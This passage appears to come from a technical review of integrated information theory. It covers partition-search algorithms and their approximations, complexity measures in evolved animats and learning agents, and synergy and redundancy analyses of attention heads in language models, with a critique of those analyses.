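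The formulas miss any dependence that does not show up between pairs, such as an exclusive-or. They also work only for measures based on the states that the system visits. Tegmark's measures that replace the rest of the system with uniform noise are infinite for Gaussian signals. Most importantly, the formulas speed up the calculation for each cut but do not reduce the number of cuts.

### Queyranne's algorithm

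Some measures are submodular, which allows a fast search. A function of a group of units is submodular if adding a unit to a small group always raises its value at least as much as adding the same unit to a larger group that contains the small one (a decrease counts as a negative rise). The mutual information between a group and the rest of the network is submodular. For example, if A and B always agree and are independent of everything else, adding B to an empty group raises the mutual information by 1 bit, while adding B to a group containing only A lowers it by 1 bit.

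Maurice Queyranne found an algorithm that minimises any such function if a group and its complement always have the same value, as they do here. It starts from one unit and adds the others one at a time, in an order that the function determines. No division that separates the last two units added has a lower value than the one that cuts off the last unit alone. The algorithm records that value and fuses the two units into one, because any better division must keep them together. Repeating this until one unit remains yields n − 1 recorded values, and the lowest is the exact minimum.

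For n units, the number of evaluations is (n³ − n)/3 + n − 1, which matches all the counts that Kitazono and colleagues report. For 20 units, that is 2,679 evaluations, compared with 524,287 divisions. For 272 units, it would be 6.7 million evaluations, compared with 3.8 × 10⁸¹ divisions.

Stochastic interaction and Φ_G are not submodular, so the algorithm might miss their minimum. Kitazono and colleagues still tried it because both measures are related to the mutual information between the histories of the parts, which is submodular. The mutual information counts all dependence between the histories, while stochastic interaction leaves some of it out and Φ_G leaves out more. They expected the algorithm to work better for stochastic interaction than for Φ_G because stochastic interaction is closer to the submodular measure.

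For networks of 14 units, the algorithm's result could be checked against an exhaustive search. With stochastic interaction, the algorithm found the true minimum in all 400 networks. With Φ_G, it found the minimum in all networks with random connections and in 97% of those made of two unconnected blocks. In the other block networks, it picked the second- or third-best division.

When the algorithm missed the best division, which separated the two blocks and had a Φ_G of exactly zero, it cut off a single unit instead and returned a positive value. Kitazono and colleagues consider these misses unimportant for the amount of integrated information, since the error was only about a tenth of the difference between the average division and the best one. But even a small error of this kind makes two separate parts look like one weakly integrated system, and the minimum is supposed to distinguish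 between these cases.

An exhaustive search was impossible for larger networks, so researchers compared Queyranne's algorithm with a random search that moves between divisions and favours those with a low loss. The two methods agreed in every trial, for networks of 50 units using stochastic interaction and of 20 units using Φ_G. With 50 units, the random search needed around 300,000 evaluations to settle, compared with 41,699 for Queyranne's algorithm. It had usually found the answer within 10,000, but there was no way to know that at the time.

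The simulated networks were easy cases for stochastic interaction. Their connections were so weak that activity passing through them shrank to about a tenth at each step. Most of the measured interaction therefore came from correlated noise, and when noise is the only source, stochastic interaction equals mutual information, which is exactly submodular. The test on real signals, recorded by electrodes on the surface of a macaque's brain, is more convincing. The algorithm found the true minimum for both measures in all 100 random selections of 14 electrodes. For stochastic interaction with all 64 signals, it agreed with the random search in all 15 one-minute segments.

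On the curves fitted by Kitazono and colleagues, a search over 100 signals takes about 200 seconds with stochastic interaction, compared with 10²⁵ seconds for an exhaustive search. With Φ_G it takes more than two days. The times for stochastic interaction grew roughly with the cube of the number of signals, as the number of evaluations does. Each evaluation also involves computing determinants, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of signals, so the total time should grow more steeply in much larger systems. Kitazono and colleagues expect the method to become impractical somewhere beyond 100 signals.

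The algorithm has two further restrictions. Dividing the loss by the entropy of the smaller part, as the 2008 measure does, destroys submodularity even for mutual information. The number of evaluations also grows as n³⁽ᴷ⁻¹⁾ for divisions into K parts, so three-way divisions of 100 signals take about 10¹². Both restrictions matter for the causal theory because version 4.0 normalises its losses and allows up to n parts.

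### Shortcuts for version 3.0

PyPhi offers two shortcuts for the causal Φ. The "cut one" option tests only cuts that sever the connections from a single unit to the rest, or from the rest to that unit. For a system of n units, that leaves 2n cuts instead of about 2ⁿ, and the lowest loss among them is an upper bound on Φ. The "no new concepts" option assumes that a cut can destroy or weaken concepts but never create new ones, so it rechecks only the concepts of the intact system. Its result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on Φ.

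Sevenius Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019), in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, tested two shortcuts, "cut one" and "no new concepts", against exact values of Φ. They generated 2,032 random networks of three to six on-off units, in which a unit switches on if its excitatory inputs outnumber its inhibitory ones, and calculated Φ for 61,224 states. Both shortcuts had a correlation of 0.999 with the exact values. "Cut one" typically overestimated Φ by 2% for single states and by 4% for a network's highest Φ, while "no new concepts" had almost no systematic error.

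These small networks favour the "cut one" shortcut. With three units, every possible cut separates a single unit, so the shortcut is exact. With six units it tests 12 of the 62 cuts, but with twenty it would test 40 of about a million. Larger networks can also more easily contain two well-connected halves with a weak link between them, and then the best cut separates the halves.

The speedup is also small. For the ring of majority gates, "cut one" reduced the computing time for seven gates from 2.75 hours to about 38 minutes. It tests one-ninth as many cuts but still searches every mechanism, purview and subset of units. Sevenius Nilsen and colleagues conclude that neither shortcut allows much larger networks. They suggest extending the idea to the divisions of mechanisms, where most of the searching takes place.

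They also tried to avoid the search over subsets by assuming that the whole network is the complex. The resulting Φ correlated at 0.94 with the exact Φ of single states. The correlation rose to 0.96 when they first removed units that have no inputs, have no outputs or can never change state. Φ for any chosen subset is a lower bound on that of the main complex, so this shortcut can underestimate Φ, while "cut one" can overestimate it.

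Sampling states also reduces the computation, because Φ in a few random states can predict the highest Φ a network reaches in any state. The correlation between the two was 0.69 with one sampled state, 0.86 with five and 0.89 with fifteen. Sampling works because networks that reach a high Φ tend to do so in several states. However, a six-unit network has only 64 states, and it is less clear how large a sample a twenty-unit network with a million states would need.

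### Substitutes that measure something else

Sevenius Nilsen and colleagues also tested measures that take much less computation because they do not follow the definition of Φ at all. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the networks matches the ranking by highest Φ (version 3.0) over all states. A value of 1 would mean the same order.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the highest Φ |
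|---|---|
| 2008 Φ, highest over all states | 0.84 |
| Number of states the network can reach | 0.83 |
| Decoder-based Φ* | 0.82 |
| Lempel–Ziv complexity of the activity | 0.72 |
| Entropy of the visited states | 0.71 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.54 |
| Mutual information | 0.31 |

Part of this agreement comes from easy cases. Many of the networks had a highest Φ of exactly 0, because they were reducible, or exactly 1, which usually meant the complex was a simple loop. Without these networks, the correlation falls to 0.70 for the number of reachable states, 0.70 for Φ* and 0.62 for Lempel–Ziv complexity.

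For most of these measures, a low score reliably indicated a low Φ, but networks with a high score had Φ anywhere from low to high. Φ*, for example, was high for a cluster of networks whose causal Φ was low. One likely reason is that Φ* cuts connections in both directions at once, so it is positive for feedforward networks and overestimates Φ in simple rings. Sevenius Nilsen and colleagues recommend such measures only for comparing groups of networks. Each measure calculated from activity gives one value for a whole recording, so none of them tracks how Φ changes from one state to the next.

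*Integrated information theory*, the critical review from April 2026, objects to calling such measures approximations. An approximation needs a well-defined quantity to approach, as estimates of transfer entropy have. The causal Φ requires the Markov property, which no realistic model of a whole brain has. On this view, a value from brain imaging is a proxy that may or may not vary with the quantity of interest. The objection doesn't apply to small simulated networks, where Φ is defined and the error can be measured, but good results there do not automatically carry over to brains.

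### Fixed partitions

Choosing the partition in advance also saves time. *Computing Integrated Information* (2016) puts the limit of exhaustive searches over two-way partitions at about 15 to 20 variables. It discusses two fixed choices, dividing the system into halves and using the atomic partition, which separates every unit from every other. A system of any size has only one atomic partition. Arsiwalla and Verschure recommend it for stochastic interaction because it provably gives the largest value of any partition. Mediano and colleagues note that it therefore provides a quick upper bound.

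The bound can be very loose. A ring of 100 on-off units in which every unit copies its neighbour has a whole-minus-sum Φ of 2 bits, but its atomic partition loses all 100 bits of time-delayed mutual information. Fifty unconnected pairs, in which the two units swap states at every step, also lose 100 bits under this partition. A measure that uses the atomic partition therefore gives the same value for a single connected loop and fifty separate systems.

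*Moving Past the Minimum Information Partition* (2016) proposes dividing the network into modules with many connections inside and few between them, and measuring the loss across their borders. The paper argues that brains process information in communities of cells, so a division into two parts is artificial. This partition would correctly give zero for the fifty pairs. For the copying ring, the best modules are ten arcs of ten units, and the loss is 10 bits instead of 2. The measure then describes how strongly the modules depend on one another, which may be more interesting, but it no longer tests for the weakest point.

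A related method still takes a minimum, but calculates Φ_G only for a few candidate divisions chosen from the network's structure. It chooses them by clustering based on correlations, a criterion that Kitazono and colleagues point out can differ a good deal from Φ. In the copying ring, if all states are equally likely, the units are independent at any one moment, so correlations between simultaneous signals would provide no basis for clustering them.

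### Pairs and other small groups

Calculating integration only between pairs of units takes the least computation. For 272 attention heads, that means 36,856 calculations, each with only two signals. Language-model and brain-imaging studies usually average the results over all pairs.

*Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) describes a way to find a network's weakest division from pairs of electrodes. The method builds a graph in which the connection between every two selected electrodes is weighted by their Φ_R, the redundancy-corrected Φ. It then splits the graph where the weights crossing between the two sides have the smallest sum, and repeats this on each side until only single electrodes remain. The best-connected group becomes the main complex. The search is fast because the sum of weights across a division is submodular.

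The weights can't be summed to get the network's total information, though. If one random on-off unit drives 50 followers that copy it, each pair of driver and follower has a Φ_R of 1 bit, so the weights around the driver add up to 50 bits, but the whole network carries only 1 bit of information from one moment to the next. Pairwise calculations also can't detect a parity rule over three or more units.

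Measuring larger groups in full is not an option, because the number of components in an information decomposition grows even faster than the number of groups. Two sources have 4 components, three have 18, four have 166, five have 7,579 and six have 7,828,352. Integrated information decomposition squares these numbers, so three units have 324 components and five have over 57 million. Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables and list four ways around this:

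- calculating only the components of interest, such as double redundancy
- using reduced decompositions whose size grows in proportion to the number of sources
- decomposing many small groups, such as all triplets, and combining the results
- using a single summary such as the O-information

For 272 heads there are 3.3 million triplets, which is feasible. Triplets can detect an exclusive-or, but not a parity rule over four units.

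The components are also hard to estimate for continuous signals that are not Gaussian. *DIPHINE* (2026) estimates integrated information decomposition with a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. Better estimators of this sort would relax the Gaussian assumption, but they would not reduce the number of components.

### The largest systems so far

According to Sevenius Nilsen and colleagues, the largest systems studied with version 3.0 of integrated information theory had 20 to 30 on-off units, and studying them required special assumptions about the networks. Without such assumptions, the practical limit was still 10 to 12 units.

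Recent progress has come mainly from proofs about regular networks, which remove the need to search for the weakest cut. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* derives that cut for networks of any size in which each unit copies one other unit, with noise, and no two copy the same one. Enumeration with PyPhi confirmed the result for networks of two to eight units, the largest of which have 510,313 directed cuts. *Same behavior, different mechanism* gives closed formulas for φ in networks where, without noise, different states would always lead to different next states.

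*Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* concerns rings in which each unit takes the exclusive-or of itself and its next two neighbours. For every ring of at least eight units whose size is not a multiple of three, Mayeux proves that the whole ring has a higher φₛ than any of its subsets. Checking this by calculation for twenty units would mean finding the weakest cut of each of about a million subsets. Mayeux also proves, without calculating big Φ, that when all units are on it exceeds 2.6 × 10⁷ at twenty units and 1.8 × 10⁴⁶ at forty. Previously, only upper bounds were known.

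Many questions need only a bound, such as whether a system's integration exceeds a certain level. In version 3.0, the loss at any single cut is an upper bound on a system's Φ. The bound is weaker in version 4.0 because normalisation selects the cut with the lowest loss per connection, which may have a larger total loss than the cut tested. If cutting all the inputs of one unit in a ten-unit system loses 0.1 ibits, φₛ is guaranteed only to be at most ten times that, or 1 ibit. In both versions, a cut that loses nothing shows that the value is exactly zero.

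## What do the measures show in evolved and simulated agents?

Researchers have tracked neural complexity and Φ over thousands of generations of very small agents evolved on a computer. Each agent, often called an animat, has a "brain" of about ten on-off units and a genome that specifies the brain's gates and connections. In each generation, the program tests every agent on a task, copies the genomes of the better performers more often, and randomly alters the copies.

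The agents' brains are small enough for exact calculation, and their wiring can contain loops, without which the causal versions of Φ are zero. The program defines every gate, so researchers know the complete transition probability matrix without estimating it. They also know each agent's fitness, which is how well it performs.

### Mazes that require one bit of memory

Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, evolved agents to cross a maze of parallel walls, each with one door at a random position. Each agent had six sensors, four internal units and two motors. While an agent stood in a doorway, one sensor showed whether the next door was to the right. The signal vanished when the agent moved on, so only agents that stored this bit could use it.

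They ran the evolution 64 times, with 300 genomes and 50,000 generations in each run, and changed the maze every 100 generations so that agents could not adapt to one layout. The best agent reached 88% of the maximum fitness. A controller designed by hand reached 93%, short of the maximum because every gate had to be slightly random. The best evolved agent needed only one of its four internal units, which stored the bit through a connection to itself.

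To compare the runs, Edlund and colleagues took an ancestor of each final population, recorded its activity in new mazes and calculated several measures:

| Measure | Rank correlation with fitness over 64 runs |
|---|---|
| Φ of the main complex | 0.94 |
| Stochastic interaction, every unit separate | 0.78 |
| Total correlation | 0.78 |
| Mutual information between sensors and the next motor state | 0.63 |
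| Time-delayed mutual information of the whole minus that of the single units | 0.55 |
| Time-delayed mutual information of the whole | 0.34 |

The last row shows that the amount of information a brain carried from one step to the next predicted fitness poorly. Dependence among its units predicted fitness much better. The runs fell into two clusters, one above 70% fitness, where agents used the door signal, and one below about 60%, where almost none did. If the clusters were equal in size, a measure that only separated them would have a rank correlation with fitness of about 0.75. Φ therefore probably ranked agents within the clusters too.

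The Φ in this study is stochastic interaction at the minimum information partition, so it includes correlations between units at a single moment, whatever their cause. The main complex usually consisted of sensors and motors and only occasionally included the memory unit. Some of this Φ may therefore come from the maze, which makes certain sensors switch on together. Behaviour may also contribute, because an agent stuck at a wall receives the same input at every step, which lowers any measure based on entropy, while a good navigator meets more varied surroundings.

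Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, repeated the experiment with 126 new runs of 60,000 generations. The correlation across runs fell to 0.79. The correlation over the generations within each run averaged 0.69 but varied widely.

Joshi and colleagues plotted Φ against fitness and found that the minimum Φ rose with fitness. They found no upper bound apart from the theoretical limit of 12 bits, so agents with the same fitness could have very different values of Φ. A near-optimal agent that they designed by hand had a Φ of 1.68 bits, just above the minimum for its fitness. They attribute the strong correlation reported in 2011 to agents whose Φ was near the minimum for their fitness.

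In these simulations, the minimum Φ rises with fitness, but the fitter of two agents can still have the lower Φ. This is weaker than the "monotonic relationship" between integrated information and adaptation that Tononi and Koch (2015) describe in *Consciousness*. Joshi and colleagues infer that each level of fitness requires some minimum complexity. But the evidence is only that this evolutionary process produced no networks below that minimum, and agents in another task performed perfectly with a Φ of zero.

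### Memory demands and agents with a Φ of zero

In *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats Exposed to Environments of Increasing Complexity*, Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) used a game in which blocks fall diagonally and the agent has to catch some sizes and avoid others. The agent is three squares wide and has two sensors separated by a blind spot, four hidden units and two motors. Only a block at least three squares wide can cover both sensors at once.

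They ran each of four tasks 50 times for 60,000 generations, starting from brains with no connections. Every 512 generations they calculated the version 3.0 Φ for each state that the brain entered during the game and averaged the values, weighted by how often each state occurred. The network could not influence its sensors, and its motors could not influence the rest of the network, so only the four hidden units could form a complex.

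| Task | Catch sizes | Avoid sizes | Mean final fitness | Runs ending with a perfect agent | Perfect agents with Φ = 0 | Mean correlation of Φ with fitness within a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94.2% | 13 | 7 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94.0% | 22 | 6 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 82.9% | 0 | – | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 79.5% | 0 | – | 0.50 |

In task 1, an agent can recognise the large block from a single moment when both sensors are on, and needs memory only to work out which way a block is moving. In task 2, neither block covers both sensors, so the agent also needs memory to judge size. Task 4 requires it to combine information from at least three time steps. Average Φ was higher in task 4 than in task 1, although fitness was lower. The difference in Φ was larger when Albantakis and colleagues compared task 1 with only the seven fittest runs of task 4, which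 matched it in average fitness.

The seven perfect task 1 agents with a Φ of zero all evolved the same wiring. Each had two hidden units that stored their own states through self-connections but formed no loop with each other, and version 3.0 does not count a single unit as a complex.

Two runs of task 1 show that integration can rise or fall as performance improves. In one, the hidden units became integrated, but Φ had returned to zero by generation 13,824, and fitness jumped at the same time. In the other, a main complex had formed by generation 51,712, and fitness rose from 87.5% to 100% by the next measurement.

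Such solutions were less successful on harder tasks. In task 4, all eight runs that exceeded 90% fitness produced integrated brains, and the best agent with a Φ of zero reached 89.8%. The best agent overall reached 97.7%, with an average Φ of 1.13. Albantakis and colleagues note that a network with a Φ of zero could in principle solve any of the tasks if it had enough units and time steps. A network with loops can reuse the same few units to store the past, whereas one without loops needs more units to store more steps. The experiments therefore support only the claim that integrated brains do better when a task needs memory and units are scarce.

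How much memory an agent needs also depends on its body. When the researchers disabled one sensor in task 1, the environment stayed the same but agents could no longer recognise a large block at a glance. Average fitness fell to 82.8%, and the brains evolved more concepts and a higher Φ. Disabling one motor also raised Φ. Random errors in 1% of sensor readings made no difference on average. The 20 runs that performed best with the errors had more concepts, but the increase in the size of their complexes was too small to rule out chance.

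Other agents may also add to the demand. *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* (2020) reports that agents evolved in groups had the highest Φ at medium group sizes. Φ was significantly lower in the two set-ups where an agent's success did not depend on the others.

In *Environment and behavior influence the complexity of evolved neural networks*, Seth and Edelman (2004) evolved networks that controlled a simulated head and eye to fixate a target. They varied the complexity of both the environment and the body, and conclude that neural complexity can selectively reflect the neural activity behind rich adaptive behaviour.

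### Selection and random drift

A rise in Φ alongside fitness doesn't show that selection favours Φ. To test the role of selection in the maze, Joshi and colleagues evolved 64 populations normally for 45,000 generations and then chose parents at random. Within 1,000 generations the highest fitness fell from 91% to 0.03%, and the highest Φ fell from 1.57 to 0.12 bits.

Selection is therefore needed to maintain a high Φ in these agents. But random mutations also destroyed the circuits that the agents used to navigate, and Φ could have fallen because the agents stopped moving through the maze. The experiment can't determine whether the agents benefit from integration itself or from having a working brain that happens to be integrated.

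Another explanation is that more of the possible solutions are integrated. Across all generations of task 1, Albantakis and colleagues found 341 different transition matrices among perfect agents with a positive Φ, compared with 60 among those with a Φ of zero. They argue that this variety should help integrated populations adapt to new conditions. Random mutation may also find integrated solutions more often because there are more of them, even if integration gives an individual agent no advantage.

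Yaeger and colleagues designed a closer control for neural complexity. Agents in their simulated world, Polyworld, see, eat, fight and mate. The agents' networks are made of continuous neurons whose connections change through learning. The founding agents have nearly the smallest possible networks and would die out if they did not evolve.

Each simulation ran twice from the same starting point. The first run used natural selection. In the second, births and deaths occurred at the same times as in the first, but the program chose at random which agents reproduced and which died. Population size was therefore identical in both runs, and mutations were statistically comparable, but in the second run an agent's behaviour no longer affected its survival or reproduction. The researchers completed ten such pairs, each lasting 30,000 time steps or about 400 generations, and calculated the one-term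 approximation C(X) from the activity of each agent's brain over its whole life.

For about the first 4,000 steps, complexity grew significantly faster under natural selection than in the random runs. It then levelled off, and the random runs overtook it at around step 7,000. From about step 8,000 to the end, the random runs were significantly more complex (roughly 0.33 versus 0.275). Yaeger and colleagues attribute the plateau to the agents reaching a "good enough" way of living, after which most changes to the network are harmful and selection keeps complexity stable. In three of the ten selected populations, complexity rose again after step 20,000, apparently because a better behaviour had spread.

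Selecting directly for complexity raised it to about 0.9, roughly three times the usual level, but the agents spent their time spinning, which would be of little use under natural selection. Yaeger (2009), in *How evolution guides complexity*, reports that complexity correlates well with behavioural adaptation only when natural selection produced the increase. A high C(X) alone is therefore poor evidence that an agent is well adapted.

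The random runs also show that network growth alone can raise complexity. Polyworld begins with networks close to the minimum size, so random changes mostly make them larger. Earlier experiments had linked rising complexity to more elaborate architecture and faster learning rates. Selection still explains why complexity at first rose faster than under drift and then stayed below the level that drift reached.

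The block-catching agents also gain connections as they evolve, starting from none. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) reports that most structural measures of such agents rise with fitness, and that the density of connections among hidden units increases with task difficulty. Denser wiring makes a loop between hidden units, and therefore a positive Φ, more likely.

The number of units does not determine whether an agent is integrated, however. Eight of the 16 perfect integrated agents in task 2 had two hidden units, the same number as at least five of the six perfect agents with a Φ of zero. The two groups differed in whether their hidden units formed a loop with each other. Researchers could measure the effect of wiring separately by comparing evolved brains with random networks that have the same number of units and connections.

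The maze agents faced no penalty for extra wiring, whereas real neurons use energy. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke, 2025) accounts for energy use, but it defines neural complexity by a network's size and structure, not by C_N.

### Agents that learn to predict

Evolution changes brains between generations, but agents can also learn during their lifetime. In Friston's theory of active inference, an agent builds an internal model of its surroundings and chooses actions that should lead to the observations it prefers. The agent's free energy measures how poorly the model predicts. For the agents that Langer and colleagues trained to steer around a track, free energy is the surprise of each observation, −log q, where q is the probability the model gave that observation beforehand. An observation with a predicted probability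 of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 0.5 has 1 bit.

Friston and others had suggested that minimising free energy might maximise integrated information, and in 2023 Olesen and colleagues reported that Φ in animats fluctuates with surprise. Langer and Ay studied how integrated information relates to an agent's interaction with its environment, in simulated agents in 2021 and in learning agents in 2024.

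Langer and colleagues calculated Φ inside the agents' internal models of two to four units. One of their measures, Φ_T, is the information that the other units' previous states provide about each unit's next state, once its own previous state and the agent's last action are known. Four-unit models with lower free energy tended to have much higher Φ_T and total correlation. Φ from version 3.0 of integrated information theory showed a similar but weaker trend. All these correlations were stronger in larger models.

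Langer and colleagues found a much weaker link when they compared values at individual moments. The correlation with surprise was between 0 and −0.3 for the version 3.0 Φ, between 0 and −0.2 for the version 4.0 Φ, and about 0 for system φ. They conclude that free energy seems to be related to the integration of information, but not necessarily to the amount of consciousness as the theory defines it.

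Agents that predicted their observations well did not tend to steer better, either. The correlation between free energy and the share of time an agent spent clear of the walls was between −0.11 and 0.02. A few agents had very low free energy even though they were stuck against a wall almost all the time, probably because being stuck makes observations easy to predict. A correlation between Φ and prediction therefore can't be used in place of one between Φ and fitness.

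When the agents learned every part of the model at once, they generally ended up repeating the same turn, and their observations became independent of their internal states. To simplify the experiment, the researchers therefore estimated the link between internal states and observations by sampling instead of having the agents learn it.

### When C_N and Φ move apart

The maze study comes closest to comparing C_N and Φ in the same agents. It found that Φ correlated well with total correlation, from which C_N can be built. Φ and total correlation agree partly by definition, because the study's version of Φ also counts correlations at a single moment.

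The causal versions of Φ can differ much more clearly from C_N. Suppose a hidden unit keeps its state through a connection to itself, changes rarely and is on half the time, and a motor copies it. The two units almost always agree, so their C_N is close to 0.5 bits, but their version 3.0 Φ is zero because the motor has no effect on the hidden unit. The block-catching agents with a Φ of zero needed some dependence among their units to play the game, so their C_N was almost certainly positive.

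Albantakis and colleagues report that time-delayed mutual information always increased during these agents' evolution, whereas Φ could fall to zero in a lineage that was still improving.

*Integrated Information and State Differentiation*, a 2016 study that also used animats, shows that a higher Φ implies greater differentiation. The converse is not always true, and the camera chip, with its unconnected diodes, is a counterexample.

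Drift raised C(X) in Polyworld but almost eliminated Φ in the maze. This difference may be due more to the starting points than to the measures. The Polyworld populations began with minimal networks, which had little complexity to lose, while the maze populations had already evolved working circuits when selection stopped.

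## What do the measures show in trained networks and language models?

Engineers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the connection weights in small steps to reduce errors. Trained networks have far more units than the evolved agents, so nobody can calculate their causal Φ exactly. Most studies instead measure synergy and redundancy between pairs or small groups of units. Two studies of language models calculated quantities from integrated information theory, but only after compressing the models' activity into three to six binary units.

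### Small trained networks

In 2017, Tax, Mediano and Shanahan applied partial information decomposition to generative neural networks and tracked the information that hidden neurons carried about a target during training. The neurons first learned redundant information, then specialised, each carrying information the others lacked.

Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) used the decomposition to define representational complexity, the average number of neurons one must read together to obtain a piece of information about the correct label. In image classifiers, it fell from layer to layer and during training. Proca and colleagues (2024) studied networks that learn several tasks. According to Riedl and Rosas's summary, synergy increased as the networks learned more diverse tasks, and tasks that require combining inputs depended on synergistic neurons. Training therefore does not raise synergy in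 every network. A likely reason is that a classifier has to make a single label easy to read out, whereas a network that combines several inputs can use information spread across its units.

*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) uses the O-information to study grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but much later suddenly starts to answer new ones correctly. The method searches all groups of two to ten variables and takes the lowest value as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy.

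Ten variables form 1,013 groups of two or more, and the lowest of that many noisy estimates would probably be negative even without any synergy. The paper also rescales the synergy and redundancy curves separately to run from 0 to 1, so its plots show when each rises but not which is larger. Riedl and Rosas still list a shift from redundancy to synergy during grokking as a conjecture to test.

### Pairs of attention heads

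*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive study of language models. The researchers gave each model 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories that ranged from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue. The model generated 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in reply to each prompt. At each token, the researchers recorded only the length of each attention head's output vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), giving a series of 100 numbers per head and prompt.

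They treated every pair of heads as a two-unit system, with each generated token as one time step, and applied integrated information decomposition (ΦID). They used two of its sixteen components: persistent synergy, which is information that stays synergistic from one token to the next, and double redundancy, which they call persistent redundancy.

For each head, they averaged both quantities over all pairs that include it. They ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank, so a head scores high if it ranks high for synergy and low for redundancy.

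In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, the average score rose and then fell from the first layer to the last, with the most synergistic heads in the middle layers. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the units were experts instead of heads. Experts are separate blocks of the network, and a router chooses among them for each token. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers a synergistic core and compare it with the similar division between redundancy and synergy in the human brain.

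Pythia-1B has published snapshots from different stages of its training, which makes it possible to test whether the inverted U comes from training or from the architecture. The earliest snapshots showed no inverted U. It appeared gradually and then stabilised, so the architecture alone did not cause it, at least in this model.

The score compares heads only within a model. The rank differences add up to zero over all heads, so every model has some heads with positive scores, even if redundancy exceeds synergy in every head. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) instead subtracts each head's average persistent redundancy from its average persistent synergy without ranking them, and uses the difference to locate important layers and choose heads to disable.

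Analyzing pairs also misses any synergy that needs three or more heads, as Riedl and Rosas point out. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) examines triples of heads in early layers of three models, including GPT-2 and BERT. It calculates how much information the three heads share beyond what their pairs account for, and the value was negative for every triple. If the shared information is the total correlation, this quantity is the O-information with its sign reversed, so a negative value means that redundancy outweighs synergy. This agrees with the study of pairs, which also found redundancy in early layers, but the analysis did not cover the middle layers, where synergy should be highest.

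### Do the scores measure interaction between heads?

A vector's length doesn't capture its direction. If a head outputs (1, 0) at one token and (0, 1) at the next, the direction of its output changes but the length is still 1. Two heads could therefore exchange information through the directions of their outputs without the recorded lengths showing it. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge leaving out the feedforward layers, which hold a large share of a model's parameters and may store much of its factual knowledge.

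It is also unclear which redundancy function they used. Their methods section gives Williams and Beer's function, but Rosas, who co-wrote the study, says in a paper with Riedl that it used the minimum rule.

The choice can matter a lot. Suppose a target Y is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. Source A shows only whether Y is 0, and source B shows only whether Y is 1. Each source alone provides 0.92 bits about Y, and together they provide 1.58 bits.

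| Redundancy function | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 0.58 bits | 0.33 bits |
| Minimum rule | 0.92 bits | 0.67 bits |

Williams and Beer's function averages the minimums for each outcome. An average of minimums can't exceed the minimum of the averages, so the minimum rule never gives less redundancy. It never gives less synergy either, because the mutual information fixes the difference between synergy and redundancy. Riedl and Rosas are probably right about which function the study used, since it relied on public code from Mediano and colleagues and the minimum rule is the usual choice for continuous signals.

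Both functions have a more serious problem. Suppose two on-off units have no connection and each keeps its own value. Both functions count 1 bit as redundant, and the ΦID equations then give 2 bits of persistent synergy. These are the same results as for two units that swap values, although here the units never interact.

For two unconnected Gaussian signals, the minimum rule gives a persistent synergy of twice the information that the less persistent signal carries about its own next value. If the output lengths of two heads each have a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive tokens, the pair scores 0.42 bits even though neither head affects the other.

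The heads with the highest scores may therefore be the ones whose activity is steady and unrelated to that of other heads. This would also explain why the network of heads had short paths between all its parts when Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues weighted its connections by synergy. When they weighted the connections by redundancy, the network split into modules. If the less persistent head in each pair sets the synergy, steady heads will have strong synergy connections to one another wherever they are, so modules are unlikely to form.

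A simple control would pair one head's activity on one prompt with another head's activity on a different prompt, which keeps each head's persistence but removes any interaction between them. If the inverted U remained, it would not be evidence of integration. The paper reports no such control, so its claim that the middle layers integrate information is less secure than its finding that they differ from the other layers.

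### Disabling and retraining heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also disabled heads in order of score, starting with the most synergistic, and compared the effect with that of disabling them in five random orders. These results do not depend on what the score means. They gave the ablated model the text that the intact model had written, so small differences could not build up from token to token. At each token, they measured the relative entropy between the two models' next-token probabilities, then averaged it over the reply.

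For example, if the intact model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the ablated model gives each a probability of 0.5, the relative entropy is 0.53 bits. In all four models tested, disabling the most synergistic units changed the probabilities more than disabling randomly chosen units.

A change in the probabilities doesn't necessarily make the answers worse, so they also tested accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, after adding random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads. Accuracy fell most when the noise was added to the most synergistic heads and least when it was added to the most redundant ones. This fits the idea that redundant units can compensate for one another.

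But the most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random heads came from all over the model, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of synergy from that of depth. Comparing the synergistic heads with random heads from the same layers would show whether the score identifies anything beyond a head's layer.

The evidence on middle layers is mixed. Other researchers have removed some of these layers with little drop in performance and concluded that they are largely redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that those studies used tasks that need little integration of information. Removing the same layers and testing the models on mathematics would check this explanation.

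In the last experiment, they trained only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. They chose the most synergistic heads, the most redundant heads or a random half. They trained each selection with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, and with reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own solutions and receives a reward for good ones. They ran each condition five times.

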